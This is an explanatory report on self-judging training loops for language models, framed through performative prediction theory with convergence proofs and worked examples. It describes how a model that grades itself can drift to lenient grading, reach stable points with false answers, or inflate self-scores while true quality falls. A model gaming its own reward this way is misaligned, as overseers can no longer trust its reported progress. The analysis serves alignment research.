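# Self-judging alignment as performative prediction: where training settles when the model is its own judge

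## A training loop in which the model is its own judge

In each round of a self-judging training loop, a language model writes answers, scores them, and is updated using those scores. The update changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Because the model uses the same weights to answer and to score, each update changes how it scores as well as how it answers.

The appeal is mostly practical, because human judgments of answers are expensive and slow to collect. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also raises the concern that the limits of human evaluators may hold back models that should outperform people. Developers already use such loops. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training in which the model also grades its own work on tasks that no simple program can check.

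Such a loop may settle or keep drifting, and the model it settles on may be good or bad. The theory of performative prediction deals with a closely related problem, in which using a model changes the data that developers collect for the next round of training.

### Rewards, preference pairs and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Researchers call the model a policy when it produces answers, a term from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model tries answers, each answer gets a number called a reward, and answers with high rewards become more likely. A program can compute the reward for a sum or a piece of code by checking the result, but no such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice. For those, researchers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*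 (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings.

The human preferences usually come as preference pairs, each with two answers to one prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The reward model is a network trained on these pairs to give the preferred answer a higher number. It is often closely related to the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers often start the reward model from the language model's own weights and add a layer that outputs a single number. In ordinary RLHF, they freeze the reward model after training it.

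A reward model makes mistakes, especially on answers unlike the ones in its training data, and a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit those mistakes, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. The standard protection is the KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model, typically the language model as it stood before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when the two are identical. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

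$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy produces, $r(x,y)$ its reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over prompts and answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from the reference model. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one of them earns a reward one point higher. With $\beta=1$, the higher-reward answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near answers on which the reward model is accurate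 and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The formula that gives the best policy for a reward can be rearranged to give the reward implied by a policy and a reference model. An answer's implied reward is high when the policy makes it more likely than the reference model does. DPO uses this to train the policy directly on preference pairs. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The KL penalty still applies because the reference model is part of the calculation.

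### One round on one prompt

DPO does not require a person to choose the winner of a pair. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) let the model choose, and their recipe is a convenient example of a single round of the loop.

For example, the model might write four different answers to the prompt "Why do onions make people cry?" The same model then uses a second prompt to grade each answer out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance, usefulness and clarity. Because grades vary between attempts, it grades each answer three times and the procedure averages the results. The averages might be 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.0 (invented figures), where the top answer is long and confident and the bottom one is short and also correct. The procedure pairs these two as a preference pair, with the long answer as the winner, and drops the middle two. It does the same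 for a few thousand other prompts, then trains the model on all the pairs with DPO.

The next round uses the updated model in both roles. If many of the winners were long, the new answers will tend to be long. The model also generates its grades from the same weights, so an update meant to change only the answers will generally change the grading too. The long answer that scored 4.3 last time might now score 4.7 or 4.0.

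The scoring step varies between systems. In the mathematical model of Fu and colleagues, an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it, with no grading prompt. *AudioRSI* (2026), which studies models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the policy's weights as a critic that compares lines of reasoning in pairs. Each line of reasoning scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and its reward is the average over all its comparisons within the group. *DeepSeek-V4* applies reinforcement learning to the grading as well, so the model learns to judge and to answer together.

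These systems also differ in how far training can move the model. *AudioRSI* adds the critic's score to a separate reward for the outcome, and *DeepSeek-V4* retains a small set of human annotations. The outcome reward and the annotations are anchors, meaning that they stay fixed as the model changes. A reference model can also be an anchor, but only if it is fixed. Fu and colleagues use the current model as the reference in each round, which limits the size of each step but not the total change over many steps.

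### Forecasts that people react to

A prediction is performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of drivers leaving a concert while an accident partly blocks the main road. Based on current traffic, the navigation service forecasts a faster trip on a small country road. Many drivers then take that road and it jams, so the forecast turns out to be wrong. A prediction can also help make itself true, as when a platform prominently displays a video it predicts people will like and more people click on it as a result.

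Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, and both lie between 0 and 1, at least one forecast equals the outcome it brings about. Suppose a candidate would win 30% of the vote after a forecast of zero, and gains 0.4 points for every point in the forecast because some voters like to back a winner. If a pollster forecasts 40%, the result is 46%, and revising the forecast to 46% changes the result to 48.4%. A forecast of 50% produces exactly 50%, so it needs no revision.

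Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, the founding paper of the field, carried the idea over to machine learning. Their central device is the distribution map,

$$\theta\;\mapsto\;\mathcal{D}(\theta),$$

which assigns to each model, with parameters $\theta$, the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. In the basic theory the map has no memory: the same model always brings about the same data, whichever models came before it.

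A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on one data point $z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A performatively stable point is a model that does at least as well as any other on the data that it has itself brought about:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

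Developers who deploy such a model, collect fresh data and retrain will get the same model back. Note that the data stay fixed at $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})$ while the candidates $\theta$ compete. For the performative optimum, by contrast, each candidate faces the data that it would bring about itself, and the winner is the model with the lowest performative risk of all:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

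An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the stable point and the optimum can differ. A model predicts the flip of a biased coin from a visible feature $X$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$. The model's predicted chance of heads is $\tfrac12+\theta X$. The actual chance is $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction affects the coin. Under squared error, the stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards the stable point, 0.25. There, for $X=+1$, the model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. At the optimum, 0.33, the model predicts 0.83 when the true figure is about 0.77. It is overconfident, but its average loss is lower (0.183 against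 0.1875) because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stability is much easier to verify, by collecting data under the current model, retraining, and checking whether the result does any better on those data. No comparable test exists for optimality, because data from one model do not show what would happen under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they already believe. Retraining reaches a stable point only under certain conditions, roughly that the model's effect on the data is weak enough.

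### What moves in a self-judging loop

Researchers have begun to apply this framework to language models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a router, a component whose choices determine which responses a system samples and therefore what the router learns from next. A self-judging loop fits the framework in much the same way.

| In the theory | A traffic forecast | A self-judging loop |
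|---|---|---|
| Model $\theta$ | The forecasting model | The language model's weights, which fix both policy and judge |
| Data from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ | Trips by drivers who have seen the forecast | Answers from the policy, with the judge's scores or preference pairs |
| Loss $\ell$ | Gap between forecast and actual travel time | The DPO loss on those pairs, or the negative of reward minus KL penalty |
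| Retraining | Fit the forecast to the new trips | Update the weights, then sample and score with the new ones |

Self-judging training fits the standard theory of performative prediction except that its scoring rule changes along with the data, and the rest of the analysis depends on this difference. In the standard theory, only the data change. A traffic forecast, for example, can change how long a trip takes, but a clock still measures the trip, and retraining doesn't alter the clock. In a self-judging loop, the reward $r(x,y)$ is really $r_\theta(x,y)$ because it depends on the model's own weights, so retraining changes the reward too.

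One can put the loop back into the standard form by counting the judge's verdicts as part of the data. The changing judge is then one more way in which $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on $\theta$, and theorems about fixed points still apply wherever their conditions hold. But a low loss no longer means the same thing. When a bank's model predicts defaults, a low loss means that the predictions match what borrowers did, whereas for a language model fitting its own verdicts, it shows only that the model's answers agree with those verdicts. Some of the theory, including *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), explicitly assumes that the target of prediction has at least a small component that the model does not influence, such as the intrinsic quality of a video. A self-judging loop without an anchor does not guarantee such a component.

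It therefore helps to keep two quantities apart. Write $u(x,y)$ for the value of an answer by a standard that training does not change, for instance whether the explanation about onions is correct. Then

$$\text{self-score}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big],\qquad \text{true quality}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[u(x,y)\big].$$

The weights $\theta$ affect the self-score through both the answers and the grades, but they affect true quality only through the answers. A rising self-score can therefore reflect better answers, more lenient grading, or both. In the onion example, the four answers averaged 3.3. Suppose the next round's answers average 4.0, but the updated model would also give the four old answers an average of 3.9. Then 0.6 of the 0.7-point gain comes from more lenient grading.

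There are good reasons to expect a gap between the two quantities. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language-model judges can be biased and tend to favour models similar to themselves. A model that judges itself is the extreme case of this similarity. Using a separate reward model does not remove the problem. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study loops in which developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, and find that the policy can drift towards answers with high reward and low quality.

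"Stable" here means only that retraining leaves the model unchanged. For example, a judge that gives every answer five out of five has a perfect self-score. Yuan and colleagues discard pairs with equal scores, so their procedure would have no pairs left to train on, and the model would be performatively stable even if all its answers were false. The KL-regularised objective also leaves the model unchanged when the reference is the current model, because the reference is the best policy when all answers earn equal rewards. If the reference is fixed at the original model, the best policy is that original model, so the update pulls the weights back towards a judge that may still be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

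## When repeated retraining settles, and why the resting point can be bad

In the coin example, each round of retraining multiplied the distance to the stable point by 0.2, so the distance fell from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002. An update that brings any two starting points closer by a fixed factor is called a contraction. Repeating it leads to the same resting point from every start. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining is a contraction in the standard case, where the loss function stays fixed.

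Write one round of retraining as

$$G(\theta)=\arg\min_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\varphi)\big].$$

In this notation, a stable point is a model for which $G(\theta)=\theta$.

### The threshold for convergence

The result depends on three numbers. The data sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit:

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

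$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If changing the model adds 0.3 to every data point, the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.3.

The other two numbers describe the loss. Smoothness, $\beta$, limits how much the slope of the loss (with respect to the model's parameters) changes when a data point or the parameters move by one unit. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, means the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, so it has a single lowest point.

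Perdomo and colleagues proved that

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon\beta<\gamma$, retraining is a contraction with exactly one stable point, and after $t$ rounds the distance to that point is at most $(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)^t$ times the initial distance. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance about a thousandfold, but if it is 0.95, the same cut takes about 135 rounds.

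The proof is short. Take two deployed models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. At $G(\theta')$, the best fit to the second model's data, the average loss on those data has slope zero. Now stay at that point but switch to the first model's data. The data have moved by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$, so by smoothness the slope there is at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$. Strong convexity turns this slope into a distance: the slope grows by at least $\gamma$ for each unit away from the minimum, so a point with slope $s$ lies within $s/\gamma$ of it. The minimum on the first model's data is $G(\theta)$, and the bound follows. (When the best fit lies on the edge of the allowed range, its slope need not be zero, but a slightly longer argument gives the same bound.)

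In practice developers rarely retrain to the exact minimum. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, showed that taking one gradient step per round has the same convergence threshold, $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. Measuring the parameters in different units doesn't help meet it, because $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ all change but $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ stays the same. They also showed that training converges below the threshold whether developers deploy a new model after every example or only after many. In their experiments, frequent deployment generally worked better when the data responded weakly to the model, and waiting worked better when the response was strong. Developers of a self-judging loop can similarly let the judge change with every batch or freeze it for a whole round.

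### What happens when an assumption fails

Each assumption is necessary, in the sense that Perdomo and colleagues found a case without it in which retraining never settles. In the simplest case, the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 once the forecast reaches ½. Under squared error, this problem has no stable point. A forecast of 1 produces the outcome 0, retraining then forecasts 0, the outcome becomes 1, and the cycle repeats forever.

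Such jumps are common. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. Preference training can have a similar discontinuity. If a judge scores answers without randomness, a tiny change in the weights can swap the winner and loser of a pair. Random variation in the scores smooths this out, because the same change then only slightly shifts each answer's chance of winning.

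Without strong convexity, repeated retraining can fail to settle even when the data barely respond to the model. Take the loss $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome $y$ be $\varepsilon\theta$. The stable point is 0. But the loss is linear in $\theta$, so its minimum is at one end of the range unless $y$ is 0. Retraining from 0.1 gives −1, then 1, then −1 again, however small $\varepsilon$ is. A loss with a sharp kink, which violates smoothness, can produce similar swings.

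Retraining can diverge if the sensitivity is too high, even if the other conditions hold. Let the outcome be $1+\varepsilon\theta$ and the loss be squared error, so that $\beta=\gamma$ and each round replaces $\theta$ with $1+\varepsilon\theta$. With $\varepsilon=2$, retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15, …. The stable point is −1, but retraining from any other value moves away from it.

One remedy is to penalise large parameters, which raises $\gamma$ and so lets retraining settle even when the data respond more strongly to the model. But retraining then settles on a stable point of the penalised problem rather than the original one. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that a strong enough penalty may remove the stable points that developers care about.

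### How retraining can converge to the worst model

Perdomo and colleagues also bounded how far a stable point can be from a performative optimum:

$$\|\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|\;\le\;\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. When the data respond weakly, this puts the two close together. But the bound can also be larger than the whole range of available models, and then it says nothing.

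Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, built a case in which it says nothing and the stable point is the worst model available. Their loss is $-\beta\theta z+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, and deploying $\theta$ always produces the data point $z=\varepsilon\theta$. Substituting the second into the first gives the performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\Big(\frac{\gamma}{2}-\varepsilon\beta\Big)\theta^2.$$

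Retraining minimises the loss with $z$ held fixed, which gives $G(\theta)=\beta z/\gamma=(\varepsilon\beta/\gamma)\,\theta$. If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining shrinks $\theta$ towards 0. But if $\varepsilon>\gamma/(2\beta)$, the bracket in the risk is negative, and $\theta=0$ has the highest risk. So when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining meets every condition of the convergence theorem and converges to the worst model.

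A bus company gives an example with $\gamma=\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.75$. It runs buses at frequency $\theta$, between 0 and 1, and earns fare income $z$ per unit of service. Its total income is $\theta z$ and its running costs are $\theta^2/2$, so its profit is the negative of the loss above. People ride more when buses come often, so $z=0.75\,\theta$. Each year the company chooses the most profitable frequency, assuming that $z$ will stay at its current value.

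| Year | Frequency $\theta$ | Profit the company expects | Profit after riders respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | – | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.281 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.158 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.089 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.050 | 0.025 |

On the latest data, every cut looks like an improvement. In the first year, the company expects profit to rise from 0.250 to 0.281, but riders leave and profit falls to 0.141. Another cut then looks sensible. The service shrinks towards nothing, where profit is zero, although full service would have earned 0.250 every year. Here $L_z=1$, so the bound on the distance between the stable point and the optimum is 1.5, which rules nothing out because no two frequencies are more than 1 apart.

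If riders respond more weakly, the same procedure gives the right answer. With $\varepsilon=0.4$, profit is $-0.1\,\theta^2$, so any service loses money and the company should stop running buses. The stable point is 0 in both cases, so the company can't distinguish them by convergence alone. It can distinguish them by its profit record, since actual profit falls every year with $\varepsilon=0.75$, whereas the losses shrink with $\varepsilon=0.4$. This check works because money has the same value every year, unlike the self-score in a self-judging loop.

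To find the optimum, the company has to account for how riders will respond before it sets the frequency. Miller and colleagues propose first estimating how the data respond to the model, then choosing the model with the lowest predicted performative risk. A company that knows $z=0.75\,\theta$ can see that profit is $0.25\,\theta^2$ and will run full service. Developers can also search by trial deployment, which is reliable if the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues proved that it is convex if $\varepsilon\le\gamma/(2\beta)$ and if, for any fixed model, the data from a compromise between two deployed models are no harder, on average, than a blend of the data from those two.

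### Beyond the threshold

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, stable points may still exist. Perdomo and colleagues showed that there is at least one if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range. But retraining may not find one, and Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether a better method could.

They show that finding a stable point is PPAD-complete, even when $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is only slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but no efficient general method for finding one is known. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for every problem in the class.

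The proof disguises other hard problems as retraining. Suppose that $T$ is a continuous map and someone wants a fixed point of it, a $\theta$ with $T(\theta)=\theta$. Use the loss $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2-\theta\cdot z$ and let deployment of $\theta$ produce the data point

$$z=(1-\lambda)\,\theta+\lambda\,T(\theta).$$

The best fit to $z$ is $z$ itself, so a stable point satisfies $\theta=(1-\lambda)\theta+\lambda T(\theta)$, which simplifies to $\theta=T(\theta)$. When $\lambda$ is small, the data nearly match the model and the sensitivity is at most slightly above 1, but finding the stable point is still as hard as finding a fixed point of $T$. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more precisely one has to locate the stable point. If a rough answer is enough, efficient methods work slightly past the threshold.

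Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem stays hard even with squared error and data that respond linearly. They also prove that any method that learns about the problem only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds. Both results are for the worst case, so a particular loop above the threshold may still settle quickly.

Farina and Perdomo get around the difficulty by letting the developers choose at random among several models for each prediction. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They find a stable mixture using no-regret learning. A learner's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero whatever data arrive.

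They proved that if one runs any such learner for $T$ rounds and then picks uniformly among the $T$ models it produced, the mixture is stable to within the regret per round. This holds for any distribution map, including those with jumps, because the learner's own models brought about the data in each round. The collected data therefore represent the mixture's data, apart from random errors that average out, and low regret means that no single model would have done much better on them.

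In the jumping forecast example, suppose the learner fits all outcomes so far instead of only the latest one. Under squared error, it then forecasts their average. Starting from 1, the forecasts are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on. The outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1, but the forecasts converge to ½, which is the best constant forecast for an even split and also the performative optimum.

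In other cases a stable mixture may be far from optimal. Stability of a mixture is a weaker property than stability of one model. Suppose the bus company runs full service on half its days, chosen at random, and no service on the rest. Its average profit is 0.125. Any fixed frequency, facing the same demand on the same days, would have earned at most 0.070, so this mixture is stable. Yet the only stable single frequency is 0, and the best frequency earns 0.250. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can have the highest possible risk, and leave open which conditions would make them optimal.

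The method can also require many deployments. For a convex loss, the gap to stability shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces this number to roughly $d\log(1/\text{gap})$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. Its method produces mixtures with a slightly stronger kind of stability, which rules out the on-and-off bus service. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma\le1$ and the loss meets the usual conditions, the average of the models in such a mixture is itself a stable model. However, a large language model has billions of parameters, so the reduction is of little use there.

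### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

Strong convexity is the assumption that most clearly fails for neural networks. Swapping two internal units of a network, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the output, so the best-fitting weights usually exist in many copies. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum. Smoothness is also doubtful, because the slope of a deep network's loss can change much faster in some regions of weight space than in others, and there may be no single $\beta$ that holds everywhere. Without strong convexity, the theorem can't be used to predict whether a loop will settle, where it will settle, or whether all starts lead to the same place.

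A weaker guarantee holds for losses that are smooth but not convex. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work by Qiang Li and Hoi-To Wai showing that, for such losses, retraining by gradient steps leads to a model where the slope of the loss is close to zero on the data that the model itself brings about. Training makes little further progress from that point, but a much better model for the same data may exist.

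Another approach is to measure sensitivity differently. Distance between weights is a poor guide to how people will react, because two networks can have very different weights and behave identically, or slightly different weights and behave very differently. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, instead measure how strongly the data respond to changes in the model's predictions. This lets them prove that training converges to a stable model even when the loss is not convex in the weights. Their proof requires a stricter measure of how much the data change, the χ² divergence, which compares the probabilities of each outcome rather than how far apart the outcomes lie. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) introduces another definition of sensitivity for nonlinear models and shows that, under this definition, its training method converges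 at a steady rate if one of the method's parameters is set suitably.

The no-regret theorem requires a learner with low regret, but not a convex loss. The standard guarantees that gradient descent has low regret do assume convexity, so developers can't simply apply them to a neural network.

### When the reward depends on the policy

Performative reinforcement learning is closer to a self-judging loop, because the reward for an action can change with the policy in use. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced it for settings such as recommender systems, where users change their behaviour in response to what the system shows them. The same definitions of stability and optimality apply, with reward replacing loss and the policy's environment replacing the data.

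Their small example has two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $\theta$, the reward is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a policy that chooses $a$ a quarter of the time gets an average reward of 0.525, the highest possible. This policy isn't stable, because the reward is then 0.55 for $b$ and only 0.45 for $a$, so retraining moves all the probability to $b$. Once the policy always chooses $b$, both actions have a reward of 0.5 and there is no reason to change again. Retraining has reduced the average reward from 0.525 to 0.5, although it moved the policy to the action that had the higher reward at the time.

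Mandal and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the reward and the environment respond smoothly to the policy and the training objective includes a strong enough penalty. The penalty plays the same role as $\gamma$ in the earlier theorem. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 (each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before) and only the rewards responding to the policy, their proof requires a penalty weight more than seven million times the sensitivity of the rewards. Much weaker penalties may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover them.

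In reinforcement learning, mixtures do not always solve the problem. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability for a mixture. With each environment held fixed, a mixture is locally stable if no small change to the policy would improve the average reward, and globally stable if no other policy would. Suppose a task has two stages, each with one safe action and one fatal action, and the same action is safe at both stages. Half the time the environment makes action 1 safe, and half the time action 2. A policy that picks at random at each stage survives 25% of the time. Favouring action 1 at a single stage helps in one environment and hurts equally in the other, so the policy is locally stable. It is not globally stable, because always choosing action 1 survives every time in the first environment and never in the second,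 or 50% of the time overall. In Mandal's full version, the environment responds to each policy by switching to the version in which that policy does worse, and no mixture is globally stable.

This obstacle arises because the policy changes what happens after each action, and it disappears if only the rewards change. Mandal proved that in that case a simple learner, which repeatedly makes highly rewarded actions more likely, produces a mixture arbitrarily close to global stability, however erratically the rewards respond. Writing an answer fits this case because adding a word to a text produces the same longer text whatever the model's weights are, so a changing judge affects only the reward. But the theorem assumes that the probability of every action in every situation can be adjusted separately, whereas a language model's weights tie all these probabilities together.

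None of these methods searches for the optimal policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first efficient method that provably finds it. The algorithm deploys slightly altered versions of the current policy and compares the rewards they earn, so its estimate of the best direction to change the policy includes the environment's response. The objective also contains a bonus for policies that keep their choices varied. If this bonus is strong enough relative to the environment's response, every point where the search can stop is close to an optimum.

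When a recommender system's reward measures something of real value, such as useful purchases, reaching the performative optimum is clearly better than reaching a merely stable point. In a self-judging loop, however, the performative optimum is only the policy that scores itself highest, and a method that accounts for how the judge responds to training may reach lenient grading sooner than ordinary retraining would.

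## A worked case with one number: a judge that leans towards the model

The convergence threshold of Perdomo and colleagues assumes a fixed loss, but adding one term extends it to a judge that changes with the model. The extended bound and the one-number example after it are this report's own derivations, not results from the literature. The general problem is still open. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a loop in which a policy and a reward model learn from each other, and describes its convergence as a conjecture.

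### The threshold with a moving judge

Write $\ell_\theta(z;\varphi)$ for the loss of a candidate model $\varphi$ on the data point $z$ when the current model $\theta$ does the judging. One round of retraining is now

$$G(\theta)=\arg\min_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell_\theta(z;\varphi)\big].$$

The judge sensitivity $\kappa$ limits how far the slope of the loss shifts when the judge changes by one unit and the data and the candidate stay the same:

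$$\|\nabla_\varphi\ell_\theta(z;\varphi)-\nabla_\varphi\ell_{\theta'}(z;\varphi)\|\;\le\;\kappa\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

Suppose that, whichever model is judging, the loss has smoothness $\beta$ and strong convexity $\gamma$. Then

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\beta+\kappa}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

The original proof bounded the slope of the new average loss at $G(\theta')$ by $\varepsilon\beta\|\theta-\theta'\|$. This proof also accounts for switching to $\theta$ as the judge, which changes that slope by at most another $\kappa\|\theta-\theta'\|$. Dividing the total by $\gamma$ gives the bound.

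So retraining has a single stable point and reaches it from any starting point if $\varepsilon\beta+\kappa<\gamma$. With $\beta=\gamma=1$, a data sensitivity of $\varepsilon=0.4$ is well below the old threshold of 1, but adding a judge sensitivity of $\kappa=0.7$ brings the total to 1.1, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

The closest published result is a theorem by Mandal and colleagues on rewards that change with the policy. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and subtract a squared penalty on those frequencies from the objective. If only the rewards change with the policy, $\kappa$ is how sensitive the rewards are to it and $\gamma$ is the weight of the penalty, so retraining converges whenever $\gamma > \kappa$. Their theorem also covers changes in the environment and requires a much larger $\gamma$.

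If we instead count the scores as part of the data, the judge's response belongs in $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ is zero. Either choice works as long as we count the response only once. Keeping $\kappa$ separate is useful because developers can set it to zero by freezing the judge, while the answers in the training data keep changing.

### Where the loop settles

Let $\theta$ be the typical length of a model's answers in hundreds of words, and suppose that the best length, $q$, is 2, or 200 words. In each round the judge gives its highest score to answers of length

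$$T(\theta)=(1-s)\,q+s\,\theta+b.$$

The number $s$ is the judge's lean, the share of this target that comes from the model's current habits rather than the best length. The number $b$ is a constant bias, here towards long answers. Training minimises $\tfrac12(\varphi-T(\theta))^2$, so each round moves the model exactly to the target.

Take $s=0.9$ and $b=0.1$. A model that starts at the correct 200 words moves to 210, then 219, then 227. In terms of the error $e=\theta-q$, each round replaces $e$ with $se+b$, and the loop settles at

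$$\theta^*=q+\frac{b}{1-s}.$$

That is 300 words, 100 too many. A judge with the same bias but no lean would be off by only 10 words. Each round, the bias adds 10 words and the judge's remaining weight on the truth removes a tenth of the current error, so the two balance when the error reaches 100 words. The contraction factor is $s$, because $\gamma=1$, $\kappa=s$ and there are no other data to respond.

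| Lean $s$ | Final error (bias of 10 words) | Rounds to cover 99% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 words | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20 words | 7 |
| 0.9 | 100 words | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 words | 459 |

A strong lean therefore makes the final error larger and delays it. After five rounds with $s=0.9$, a model that started at 200 words is only 41 words off, so developers who stop there avoid most of the final error.

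The same loop improves a model that starts at 500 words. Its answers shrink to 480 words, then 462, and eventually 300. In both runs, the gap between the model's length and the judge's target narrows by 10% per round, so training appears to go equally well in the record whether the model is approaching the best length or moving away from it.

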